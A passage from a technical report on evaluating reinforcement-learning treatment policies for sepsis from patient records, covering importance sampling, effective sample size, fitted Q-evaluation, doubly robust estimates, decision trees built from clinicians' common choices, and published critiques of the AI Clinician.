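In the table the weights add up to 200, so both methods give 75%. If clinicians had happened to treat 30 of the mildly ill patients instead of 20, and 27 had survived, the weights would add up to 250, and the basic method would give 97.5% while WIS would give 78%. The basic method is right on average over many datasets, but a single estimate can fall outside the possible range. When Gottesman and colleagues applied unweighted methods to their sepsis cohort, the estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. WIS always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, but it is somewhat biased.

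The effective sample size (ESS) measures how unevenly the weights are spread:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the table, the ESS is 200² / (20 × 5² + 80 × 1.25²) = 64, so the 100 treated patients count as 64 equally weighted ones. If one patient had all the weight, the ESS would be 1.

### How fast the matching patients run out

Most learned policies are deterministic, meaning they always pick the same action in a given state. A patient then has a non-zero weight only if clinicians chose the policy's dose in every window.

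In their sepsis experiments, Matsson and colleagues tested policies on 2,297 patients, with up to 24 hours of data each. If clinicians chose the target policy's dose 40% of the time in every four-hour window, about 0.4% of patients (0.4⁶), or nine people, would match the policy in all six windows. If seven of the nine survived, the data would fit a true survival rate anywhere from 40% to 97%. Over 18 windows, the longest stay in the AI Clinician's data, about one patient in 15 million would match.

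| Clinicians choose the policy's dose in | Expected matches among 2,297 after 6 windows | After 18 windows |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of windows | 9 | 0.0002 |
| 60% | 107 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 602 | 41 |
| 90% | 1,221 | 345 |

Giving a reward in every window eases the problem a little, because a reward in window 2 needs to be weighted only for the first two decisions. If the only reward is for survival, the patient's treatment has to match the policy throughout the stay.

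The table assumes the same chance of a match in every window. In practice, patients who need little treatment match more often, and short stays match more often than long ones. Of Gottesman and colleagues' 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average kept a non-zero weight under the learned policy. These patients stayed for 3.7 windows on average, compared with 13 for the whole cohort. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action in each state kept only 167 patients, with an average stay of six windows. The counts of 25 and 167 include every patient with a non-zero weight, however small, so the ESS would be the same or lower.

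In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues describe the result as an effective sample of "only a few dozen". They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

The AI Clinician team avoided zero weights by assuming that the policy followed its own recommendation 99% of the time, but one disagreement still removes almost all of a patient's weight. Suppose the policy splits the remaining 1% evenly among the 24 other doses, and clinicians chose the recommended dose 40% of the time and one particular other dose 10% of the time. A window with the recommended dose multiplies a patient's weight by 0.99/0.4, or about 2.5, and a window with the other dose multiplies it by about 0.004. The patient therefore counts about 600 times less after a disagreement than after a match. A policy that actually spreads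 its recommendations over two or three common doses keeps many more patients, which is partly why Gottesman and colleagues suggest it. The clinician would then choose among the recommended doses.

### Bad policies with good scores

Patients whose treatment matched a policy differ from those whose treatment did not, and because so few match, this difference can determine the policy's estimated value. Gottesman and colleagues scored a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, and under weighted importance sampling it appeared to beat every other policy, including the clinicians'. The only patients who matched it had needed no treatment, and most of them survived. In *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021), Matsson and Johansson likewise found that importance sampling ranked the AI Clinician above the clinicians' own policy, and a policy of giving no drugs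 above both. In the sepsis experiments of Matsson and colleagues, random treatment scored highest.

Perfect weights would correct for differences in how ill the patients were. But a severely ill patient whom clinicians left untreated for the whole stay would need a very large weight, and the records may contain no such patient, in which case the estimate describes only the patients they do contain.

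Many researchers, including the AI Clinician team, plot mortality against the difference between the recorded and recommended doses. The policy seems right if mortality is lowest where the difference is zero. Gottesman and colleagues made these plots for their own learned policy and got the expected U shape. They also got U shapes for policies of random treatment and no treatment, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

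Much of this comes from how researchers group doses. A patient who received 2,000 mL of fluid in one window is 2,000 mL away from a recommendation of no fluid, about 1,975 mL from the AI Clinician's second fluid level (median perhaps 25 mL) and about 1,885 mL from its third (median perhaps 115 mL). All three recommendations put the patient near the far end of the plot, and only a recommendation of the highest level makes much difference. The plot mostly shows that patients who received large doses died more often, which they did because they were sicker. Gottesman and colleagues advise against such plots and recommend asking clinicians whether the policy makes sense.

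They also showed that a policy's score is weak evidence about the method that produced it. They grouped patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated this four times with different random starts. The new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Because the policies differed this much, a good estimate for one would not be a reason to trust the others.

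### Estimating what clinicians would have done

Calculating the weights requires dividing by the clinicians' probability of choosing each dose. Patient records don't include this probability, so researchers estimate it with a behaviour model, and small errors in that model multiply over a stay. If clinicians gave a dose 10% of the time and the model estimates 4%, each window with that dose multiplies the patient's weight by an extra 2.5, making it almost 16 times too large after three such windows.

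Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured the effect in a simple simulation of an agent moving around a map for 15 steps. When the estimated probabilities were off by an average of 0.06, the estimated value could be wrong by more than 50%.

They then compared behaviour models on sepsis records. The important property is calibration, meaning that among patients to whom a model assigns a 20% chance of a certain dose, about 20% should have received it. The table shows how much probability each model put on the wrong doses, where 0 is a perfect match.

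| SOFA score | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 5–9 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 10–13 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 14–23 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The nearest-neighbour model looks up the most similar past patients and counts the treatments they received. It was the best calibrated at every level of severity, and the neural network was worst for the sickest patients, for whom there is the least data. The comparison may favour the nearest-neighbour model, because Raghu and colleagues had no true probabilities to compare with and instead used the treatments of similar patients in the test set.

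A second experiment is better evidence. The team split the records in two and used the clinicians' decisions in one half as the target policy. They estimated that policy's value from the other half and compared the estimate with the outcomes of the policy's own patients. When they split patients at random, the mean squared error was 2.48 with nearest neighbours and 4.04 with the neural network. When one half contained only patients who never received vasopressors, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. Both target policies were much closer to ordinary practice than most learned policies are, so errors for a learned policy could be larger.

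Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that fitting the behaviour model to the same patients whose outcomes are being weighted often gives smaller errors than using the true treatment probabilities. The example above shows why. Clinicians happened to treat 30 of the 100 mildly ill patients, although the true probability was 20%, and the basic method gave 97.5%. Estimating the probability from the same patients gives 30%, which lowers the weight of each treated patient in this group from 5 to 3.33 and brings the estimate back to 75%.

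### Learning the outcome instead

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the target policy's Q-values by regression, using every recorded window, whether or not the clinician's treatment matched the policy's.

1. Start with a Q-value of zero for every state and action.
2. For each recorded window, compute r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)), where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the dose that the target policy would give there.
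3. Fit a model that predicts these numbers from the state and the recorded dose.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the Q-values settle, then average Q(s₁, π(s₁)) over the patients' first windows.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes the same procedure as minimising a loss, the average of (Q(s, a) − r − γQ(s′, π(s′)))². The algorithm doesn't search for the best dose, because the policy is already fixed.

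The method still needs overlap. Suppose 40 patients in state B received a low dose and 30 survived, while two received a high dose and both survived. On the scale from −100 to +100, the low dose is worth 50 and the high dose 100. If the policy gives the high dose in B and the discount factor is 0.99, every window that leads into B gets a value of 99 in step 2. That value rests on two patients, even if a thousand windows lead into B and make it look well supported. Unlike importance sampling, the method produces no weights that would reveal the problem.

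Researchers sometimes skip fitted Q-evaluation and report the Q-values that the learning algorithm produced while it searched for the best policy. This tends to overstate the policy's value, because the algorithm picks the highest estimates, and some of those are high only by chance. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. Across about 450 runs, the learning algorithm's Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Importance sampling was no use because the ESS was 0.21% of the patients. Fitted Q-evaluation showed a small gain that was barely statistically significant, but the paper attributes it to confounding, which none of these methods can detect.

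Model-based evaluation estimates transition probabilities from the records and uses them to simulate patients treated under the policy. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) describes the usual form. Each simulation starts from a test patient's first state, draws doses from the policy and next states from the model, and adds up the rewards. The results vary little from run to run, but their accuracy depends on the model, which has to predict the effects of doses that clinicians rarely gave.

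Gottesman and colleagues found such estimates far too optimistic. Their model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 windows, a policy that saved every patient would be worth about 51. To reach 70, it would also have to shorten the average stay to about seven windows.

Doubly robust estimates start from a model's prediction and use the weighted patients to correct it. For one decision:

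value = average of [Q(s, π(s)) + w × (R − Q(s, a))]

In the first example, suppose the model predicts 85% survival with norepinephrine for mildly ill patients and 70% for severely ill ones, when the true rates are 90% and 60%. The model's own estimate is then 77.5%. Survival was 5 points higher than predicted among the 20 treated mild patients and 10 points lower among the 80 treated severe ones. The correction is (20 × 5 × 5 − 80 × 1.25 × 10) / 200 = −2.5 points, which gives the right answer of 75%. The answer would also have been right if the model had been right and the weights wrong, because the corrections would have averaged zero. The estimate goes wrong when both are wrong. For example, if the behaviour model also put the severe patients' chance of treatment at 40% instead of 80%, their weight would double and the estimate would be 70%.

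With sepsis records, both parts of a doubly robust estimate usually contain errors. In the tests by Raghu and colleagues, the model alone had a squared error of 0.18 when the patients were split at random, and 3.87 when one half had never received vasopressors. The doubly robust estimate depended mostly on the model in both tests, so a better behaviour model barely improved it. Gottesman and colleagues' weighted doubly robust estimate was higher for their learned policy than for the clinicians', but this possible advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without a model.

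### Many estimators and some simple baselines

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how much the choice of estimator and reward affects which sepsis policy looks best. They compared four reinforcement-learning policies, a network trained to imitate clinicians, and five simple rules such as random treatment, no drugs, and the highest dose of both drugs for everyone. They ran 17,550 evaluations across nine measures, three rewards, 13 groups of MIMIC-III patients and five random seeds.

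The table shows some results for one reward, based on NEWS2, a warning score calculated from routine bedside readings. The reward subtracts the patient's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, in each window and another 1 for a death, so values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' own patients averaged −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 |
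| Highest dose of both drugs | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

Under weighted importance sampling, random treatment scores higher than the clinicians and almost as high as the best learned policy in the table. The doubly robust estimates are harder to believe because they rank giving everyone the highest dose above imitating clinicians, and they put every policy far above what the clinicians achieved. The deep Q-network ranks first under both methods, but its choices agreed very little with the clinicians' (0.06 on an agreement score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the imitating network).

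Luo and colleagues use the simple rules to test the estimator. If it rates a rule that no clinician would follow above the clinicians' own decisions, it is probably unreliable, and its ranking of the other policies is suspect too. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the estimator is reliable.

Luo and colleagues also found that the behaviour model's errors were largest where it gave low probabilities, which produce the largest weights. Calibration did not help. After they rescaled the network's probabilities, more of them were close to 0 or 1, the largest weights grew, and some simple rules still beat the clinicians. This seems to contradict Raghu and colleagues, but they changed the type of model, while Luo and colleagues applied temperature scaling. That method adjusts all of a network's probabilities with a single number, so it cannot correct a model that is too confident about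 some patients and wrong about the sickest.

### Evaluation in 2026

Researchers still use these methods, and report more about when they fail. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026), by a different team from the ventilator study, reports diagnostics of the weights for 500 test patients. The policy had an ESS of 1.9. One patient carried two-thirds of the total weight, even though the team capped each window's ratio at 20, which changed 47% of the ratios. For random treatment, one patient carried 99% of the weight. Lee et al. correctly point out that this ESS is not the number of patients available to fitted Q-evaluation, but fitted Q-evaluation then has to predict what the matching patients would have shown.

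Other studies still use weighted importance sampling. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes using it on 6,928 held-out MIMIC-IV patients and randomly resampling them 10,000 times to get a confidence interval. Resampling measures uncertainty well when many patients contribute to the estimate, but when a handful carry most of the weight, the interval can be too narrow because each resample reuses the same few people.

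An ESS does not show whether the weights have made the patients comparable. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) tests whether treated and untreated patients resemble each other after weighting. In its sepsis data, balance was achievable for about the first two time steps. Fewer possible actions would improve balance, and shorter stays might. Researchers usually cap or normalise the weights to make the estimates steadier, but according to the study, they cannot check balance with weights altered in these ways.

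Two estimators can also give different answers to a question as simple as whether to give fluid. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it, using MIMIC-III sepsis patients. Values are based on SOFA scores, so lower is better. A standard method gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with overlapping intervals. A method that allows for treatments missing from the records gave 62.1 and 68.6, with a clear gap. The records alone are not enough to determine which method is right.

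Some newer methods weight each window by how often the target policy would reach its state and choose its action, which avoids multiplying ratios over a whole stay. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects such weights and reduces the average error from 2.99 to 0.71 on one set of standard benchmark tasks, which don't involve patients.

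### What a tree changes

A tree that gives one dose per leaf is as hard to evaluate as a deterministic network. If the two recommend the same doses, each patient gets the same weight under both, so the effective sample size is the same and the patient records provide no more evidence for the readable tree than for the network it copies.

The leaves let readers see where there is little evidence. The table uses the invented tree from the start of this report and adds counts of how often clinicians gave the recommended treatment.

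| Leaf | Recommendation | Windows | Clinicians did this in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No fluid, moderate norepinephrine | 1,400 | 420 (30%) |
| B | 500 mL fluid, low norepinephrine | 900 | 225 (25%) |
| C | 1,000 mL fluid, no norepinephrine | 60 | 2 (3%) |
| D | No fluid, no norepinephrine | 9,640 | 7,712 (80%) |

A patient might spend two windows in leaf B, one in A and three in D. The chance that clinicians treated such a patient as the tree recommends in all six windows is 0.25² × 0.3 × 0.8³, or about 1%, and a patient who matched would have a weight of 104. If one of the windows in D were in C instead, the chance would be 1 in 2,500 and the weight 2,500. One such patient could determine the whole estimate, and the table shows which leaf causes the large weight.

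Researchers can then apply the tree only in leaves A and D and let clinicians decide in B and C, which makes the ratios in B and C equal to 1. The first patient's chance of a match rises from 1% to 15%, and the weight falls to 6.5. The narrower policy makes fewer recommendations, but researchers have a better chance of estimating its value. For a neural network, they could count the treatments of similar patients but would first have to decide which patients are similar.

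A readable model of the clinicians' behaviour helps in a similar way. Matsson and Johansson built one that compares each new patient with prototypes, which are representative past cases. Applying their method to the AI Clinician made it easier to describe how the policy differed from practice, find states without overlap and identify which patients drove the estimated benefit.

Counts by leaf can still overstate the support for a recommendation. The 420 windows in leaf A might all have a mean arterial pressure between 55 and 64 mm Hg. The table would then show 30% support for the recommendation, even though there is none for a patient with a pressure of 45. Splitting the count by pressure or listing the patients included in it would reveal this.

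## Trees built from what clinicians most often do

The further a policy departs from normal practice, the fewer past patients there are to test it on. Some researchers therefore fit a decision tree that predicts what clinicians did, then recommend the treatments that clinicians chose most often in each leaf.

### Turning a leaf into a recommendation

Fitting a tree to clinicians' choices, a form of behaviour cloning, works almost the same way as distillation, except that each window is labelled with the dose the patient received instead of a teacher's recommendation. Each leaf groups similar windows and records the share in which clinicians gave each dose. The algorithm does not use outcomes, so the finished tree describes current practice but not which doses worked.

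To turn the description into a policy, Matsson and colleagues keep only the k most common treatments in each state and rescale their shares to add up to 100%:

π(a | s) = b(a | s) / Z_k(s) if a is one of the k most common treatments in state s, and 0 otherwise

Here b(a | s) is the model's estimate of how often clinicians give treatment a in state s, and Z_k(s) is the sum of b over the k most common treatments. The following invented leaf holds 1,000 windows in which the patient had low blood pressure and was already on norepinephrine.

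| Treatment | Clinicians | Policy, k = 1 | Policy, k = 2 | Policy, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fluid, moderate norepinephrine | 40% | 100% | 62% | 50% |
| 250 mL fluid, moderate norepinephrine | 25% | 0 | 38% | 31% |
| 500 mL fluid, high norepinephrine | 15% | 0 | 0 | 19% |
| The other 22 combinations | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rescaling makes the policy easier to evaluate because the importance-sampling ratio π/b is 1/Z_k for every treatment the policy allows. No single window can therefore produce a very large weight. The next table applies this to 2,297 patients who each spend six windows in leaves like this one.

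| k | Share of clinicians' choices kept | Ratio per matching window | Patients who match in all six windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 65% | 1.54 | 173 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.25 | 602 |
| 25 | 100% | 1 | 2,297 |

With k = 25, the policy matches what clinicians already do. A smaller k gives clearer advice but leaves fewer patients to test it on.

When k is above 1, a clinician still has to choose among the listed treatments, and Matsson and colleagues suggest using the percentages as a guide. But the estimated value is for a policy that draws treatments at random in exactly those proportions. A clinician who always took the first treatment would be following the k = 1 policy, and one who chose by bedside judgement would be following a policy that nobody has evaluated.

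The team also tried a version that looks at the k most common treatments in a leaf and picks the one whose patients did best on average. Suppose 80% of patients survived after the most common treatment above and 84% after the second. With k = 2, this version recommends the second treatment to everyone in the leaf. The four-point gap could easily be chance. Even if every window came from a different patient, the data would fit a true difference anywhere from about −2 to +10 points.

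Matsson and colleagues justify comparing patients within a leaf on the grounds that these patients had similar chances of getting each treatment. If the state contains everything relevant and the tree is deep enough, the remaining differences in treatment come from clinicians' habits rather than patients' needs. But each leaf had to hold at least 1% of the training data, which limited the trees' depth and allowed at most 100 leaves per tree. A leaf that large can mix patients whom a clinician would treat differently.

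### Soft splits and a learned history in POETREE

An ordinary tree sends each patient down one branch at every question. *POETREE* describes a method for imitating clinicians with soft splits, which give each branch a probability instead:

probability of the right-hand branch = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of the patient's measurements, and the algorithm learns the weights w and the constant b for each question. In an invented example, a question uses only temperature, with w = 2 and b = −76. A patient at 38.0 °C has a 50% chance of going right, and one at 38.5 °C has a 73% chance. If the next question sends the 38.5 °C patient right with a probability of 60%, the leaf at the end of that path has a probability of 0.73 × 0.60, or 44%. The tree uses the prediction from the leaf with the highest probability.

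Soft splits let the algorithm adjust all the questions together, because the predictions change smoothly with the weights. Every patient also helps fit every question, which is useful when there are only a few thousand patients.

The algorithm grows the tree during training, starting from a small one. It replaces a leaf with a new question and two leaves, trains the new part, and keeps the question only if predictions improve on patients set aside for validation. When no further split improves these predictions, it retrains the whole tree and removes branches that patients rarely reach. In the main experiment, the trees were about three questions deep and had roughly 40% fewer parameters than trees of the same depth that were not grown this way.

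Each leaf also predicts the next readings and produces a short list of numbers that summarises the patient's history. At the next visit, this summary shifts the thresholds. If it adds 1 to the sum in the temperature example, the threshold falls from 38.0 to 37.5 °C, so the same question becomes more sensitive in a patient with earlier signs of infection. A reader sees a new tree at each visit, and its thresholds depend on numbers with no clinical meaning.

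The researchers tested the method on 1,625 patients with suspected Alzheimer's disease, predicting whether doctors ordered an MRI scan, and on 4,222 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, predicting whether they received antibiotics. They also asked five UK clinicians to rate how well they could understand each model of the scan decisions.

| Model | Readability, out of 10 | AUROC, scans | AUROC, antibiotics |
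|---|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | 9.3 | 53% | 50% |
| *POETREE* | 8.3 | 62% | 68% |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | 44% | 65% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 | 59% | 67% |

The readability scores and the AUROC figures come from different versions of the tree. Each split in the trained tree tests a weighted sum of all the measurements, which is hard to read, so the researchers kept only the largest term in each sum before showing the tree to clinicians. On the scan data, this lowered AUROC from 62% to 59%, the same as the neural network's. Oddly, INTERPOLE, the belief-based method, did worse than guessing, although Hüyük and colleagues had reported 60% for it on the same kind of decision.

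The learned trees made clinical sense. In them, scans stop once a patient clearly has dementia, as a published guideline advises, and antibiotics depend on fever and abnormal white blood cell counts. The experiments covered only yes-or-no decisions, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for choosing among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The recurrent tree that did badly on sepsis in Matsson's comparison also scored about two points lower on the MRI decisions than an ordinary tree given summaries of patient history.

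### A separate tree for switching

Because clinicians often continue the current treatment, a tree that predicts their choices tends to split on the previous treatment first and then repeat its other splits in each branch. Matsson and colleagues avoid this by using one tree to predict whether the treatment changes and another to predict the new treatment. They train the second tree only on cases where the treatment changed.

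The combined probabilities are:

P(previous treatment) = 1 − p

P(any other treatment a) = p × q(a)

p is the probability of a switch, and q(a) is the second tree's probability for treatment a after removing the previous treatment and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. Suppose a patient takes drug X and has a 20% chance of switching. The second tree gives 40% to X, 45% to Y and 15% to Z. Without X, the shares of Y and Z become 75% and 25%, so the final prediction is 80% for X, 15% for Y and 5% for Z.

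The team tested this on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. For sepsis, they used the AI Clinician's code to process the first 24 hours of each stay into 4-hour windows. The state had 20 variables, including the previous doses of fluid and vasopressor. They repeated the experiment 50 times with different random splits of the patients.

| Model | AUROC, arthritis | AUROC, sepsis |
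|---|---|---|
| One tree | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| Separate tree for switching | 92.8% | 86.0% |
| Separate trees for switching and for the first treatment | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Recurrent neural network | 91.8% | 88.1% |

In arthritis, the three-tree model beat the neural network, and its probabilities were the best calibrated. Most of the gain came from the tree for the first treatment, which is easy to predict because guidelines favour one class of drug. In the switching tree, patients taking only a conventional drug switched at 33% of visits, and at 46% if their disease was highly active, compared with 11% of visits overall.

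In sepsis, splitting the prediction did not help, and the neural network performed slightly better. Matsson and colleagues explain that arthritis patients see their doctor every few months and face a clear choice between staying on a treatment and switching, whereas clinicians adjust fluids and vasopressors continuously. The dose levels may add to the problem. With the AI Clinician's levels, a patient who receives 170 mL of fluid in one window and 190 mL in the next counts as having switched treatment, even if nobody decided to change the dose.

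Sepsis doses were also harder to predict here than in the earlier comparison, where ordinary trees reached about 92%. One reason may be that this study covered only the first day, when clinicians change doses most often.

### Scores for the sepsis policies

The team used the three-tree model for the policies in both diseases and evaluated those policies with weighted importance sampling. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, without discounting, so a value of 71.6 corresponds to 85.8% survival. The ranges cover the middle half of the results from the 50 splits.

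| Policy | Estimated value | Range | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 70.7–72.2 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment (k = 1) | 74.1 | 66.8–82.9 | 64.1 |
| Two most common | 74.6 | 72.0–79.4 | 277.7 |
| Three most common | 75.1 | 73.7–76.6 | 628.9 |
| Best outcome among the two most common | 80.7 | 75.7–93.9 | 15.5 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 68.5–95.5 | 6.9 |
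| Q-learning on clustered states | 86.0 | 80.3–92.3 | 14.0 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 70.9–98.9 | 1.7 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 76.3–88.2 | 19.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 34.4–85.2 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 59.7–99.6 | 1.6 |

The estimate that random treatment saves about 99% of patients is unreliable. Its effective sample size is 1.6, so one or two patients supply nearly all the weight in each split, and most sepsis patients survive. If one randomly chosen patient carried all the weight, the estimate would be +100 in about 86% of splits and −100 in the rest. The typical score would then be perfect without measuring how well the treatment works.

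The paper calls these values averages, but 97.9 cannot be a mean. A quarter of the scores were 59.7 or lower and none can exceed 100, so the mean is at most about 90. It is probably a median, so it doesn't reflect the splits in which the heavily weighted patient died.

The deep Q-network's score of 89.3 is based on almost as few patients as the random policy's score, so it is no more reliable. The other reinforcement-learning policies did little better, although batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning are designed to avoid actions that are rare in the data. Stronger constraints might have helped, as they did when Lan et al. raised their network's agreement with clinicians to 90.6%. The comparison therefore does not show that every such policy is impossible to evaluate.

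The tree-based policies have far more support, but their estimated gains are small. Giving the most common treatment would raise survival from 85.8% to about 87.1%. With 64 equally weighted patients, the margin of error is roughly eight percentage points, so the policy could also be worse than current practice. The policy with three treatments has an estimated gain of 1.8 points and a narrower margin of about 2.6 points, but it differs less from what clinicians already do.

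Matsson and colleagues used no other evaluation method, and they acknowledge that doubly robust estimates might vary less. They publish their arthritis trees but no sepsis tree, so clinicians cannot inspect the rules behind the 74.1.

### Copying the majority

A policy built from common treatments cannot recommend a treatment that clinicians rarely give. It can also lower survival. Suppose that in one leaf 70% of patients get liberal fluid and 80% of them survive, while the other 30% get restricted fluid and 90% survive. Overall survival is 83%. If the two groups are equally ill, a policy that gives everyone the most common treatment lowers survival to 80%, because the remaining patients now get the worse treatment too. If the survival rates were swapped, the same policy would raise survival from 87% to 90%. Matsson and colleagues hope for the second case, in which the policy reduces unwarranted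 differences between clinicians.

The MIMIC-III records come from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, so the most common fluid dose in a leaf reflects usual practice there in those years. Clinicians who follow the tree today could be returning to a practice that their profession has since questioned.

The most common action is often to continue the current treatment. If clinicians start a vasopressor in 10% of windows among patients not already on one, about 47% of these patients would receive the drug over six windows. A tree that recommends the most common action would start it only in a leaf where most clinicians did. The tree's score could be too high for the same reason as the score of Gottesman and colleagues' no-treatment policy.

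The arthritis results may have the same weakness. In Matsson's published switching tree, only one leaf, with 1% of the visits, has a switching probability above 50%. For nearly all other visits, the most common choice is to stay on the current drug. This policy had an effective sample size of 406 out of 779 patients, and its estimated disease activity was 1.8 points lower per visit than under current practice, on a scale where 10 separates low from moderate activity. But patients often stay on a drug because it is working, and the tree's coarse categories may not fully adjust for that. When the team raised the probability of switching instead, estimated disease activity also fell in most cases, though with much more uncertainty. The estimates therefore favour both less switching and more, which is a reason for caution.

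Matsson and colleagues concede that their policies may not be the best that the data could yield, but argue that "what cannot be evaluated has limited practical value". This is a strong argument against a policy whose score depends on two patients. Reinforcement learning can also repeat clinicians' errors, because if every clinician makes the same mistake, the records contain no better treatment for it to find.

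The reply is weaker for sepsis than for arthritis. Confirming a gain as small as the one estimated for the most common treatment would take roughly 2,800 equally weighted patients, more than the test set contains. The outcome-guided versions have larger estimated gains, but their effective sample sizes are below 20, like those of the reinforcement-learning policies.

The tree is useful as a description of practice even if nobody adopts its recommendations. A leaf where clinicians chose three treatments 40%, 25% and 15% of the time may show that they disagree about how to treat similar patients. If clinicians reading the leaf find no medical reason for the differences, those treatments are good candidates for a randomised trial.

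## What clinicians and critics found by inspecting recommendations

A policy can have a good estimated value and still recommend treatment that no intensive-care doctor would give. Soon after the AI Clinician appeared in 2018, other researchers began checking what such a policy would recommend for individual patients. Later teams developed systematic ways to inspect a policy or its value estimate, and some researchers showed recommendations to clinicians and recorded their reactions.

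### A patient with low blood pressure and no treatment

Jeter, Josef and colleagues published an early critique in 2019, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The original code was not yet public, so they rebuilt the system from its published description. They used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided each stay into 1-hour windows instead of 4-hour ones. About 40% of these patients died. The best rebuilt policy had an estimated value of 40, equivalent to about 30% mortality, so by the usual measure it was clearly better than the clinicians.

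Jeter and colleagues plotted one patient's mean arterial pressure alongside the doses clinicians gave and the doses the policy recommended. Between about hours 20 and 35, the pressure was often below the usual target of 65 mm Hg, yet the policy recommended no treatment.

The critics first blamed the reward, which counted only survival and so gave the algorithm no credit for restoring blood pressure. They also objected to the AI Clinician's 4-hour windows, which can hide a brief fall in pressure and so teach a policy to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. The objection to the windows is sound, but it does not explain the recommendation for their own patient, because their rebuilt version used 1-hour windows.

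Their third explanation was that importance sampling taught the algorithm to avoid the treatments given to patients who died, because matching the clinicians in those cases would lower its score. This is partly wrong, because the AI Clinician learned its doses from transition counts. Its designers used importance sampling only to score the finished models and choose among them. A simpler explanation is that the sickest patients receive the most treatment and often die, so the algorithm rates heavy treatment as harmful.

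Jeter and colleagues' strongest point came from a figure in the original paper. In most of the 500 models, never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. About two-thirds of the patients had never received a vasopressor, so giving neither drug would often match what clinicians did for the healthier patients.

### The AI Clinician team's reply

Komorowski and colleagues replied the following month. They called the patient "cherry-picked" and noted that the recommendations came from a different model, trained on a small part of the original data. Including only patients who had received both drugs also removed one of the hardest decisions in medicine, whether to start a drug at all. The patient's own clinicians had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues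 suspected an outside reason and suggested that the patient should perhaps not have been in the training data.

The defense of the survival reward was based on trials in which the choice of blood pressure target made no difference to mortality. Other trials had shown that treatments can improve short-term readings and still worsen survival.

They attributed the no-drug policy's high score to the healthy patients who matched it. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI policy's score, because a policy that benefited from it would mostly have recommended no treatment, and the AI policy recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave.

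The reply is clearly right on some points. One patient from a different model is weak evidence about the AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues had also calculated that 83.5% of patients in the second database had sepsis, a figure they called absurd. Komorowski and colleagues showed that this calculation left out more than 900,000 patients without antibiotics or cultures, and that including them lowers the figure to about 10%.

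The reply on the no-drug policy is less convincing. If an estimator ranks no treatment above the clinicians because of which patients' treatment happened to match it, its ranking of the AI policy above the clinicians is also in doubt. The same bias can favour a policy that recommends vasopressors to many patients, because most of its score can still come from a few whose treatment matched it and who happened to do well.

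Komorowski and colleagues also claimed that the policy avoids treatments clinicians hardly ever gave. But by their own count, clinicians chose the recommended action at most 5% of the time in 237 of the 750 states. They did not examine those states in their reply, but another team did a year later.

### Simulated courses next to real ones

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its released code, using 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III.

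1. Choose suspicious cases. These are states in which the policy recommends much more aggressive treatment than clinicians gave, or patients for whom the model predicts a far better outcome than the real one.
2. Simulate what the model expects. Starting from the patient's recorded state, take the policy's dose, draw the next state from the model's transition probabilities, and repeat until the simulated patient survives, dies or reaches 20 windows.
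3. Compare the simulated courses with the real one and with the doctors' notes, look for anything medically implausible, and then check whether it is common in the whole dataset.

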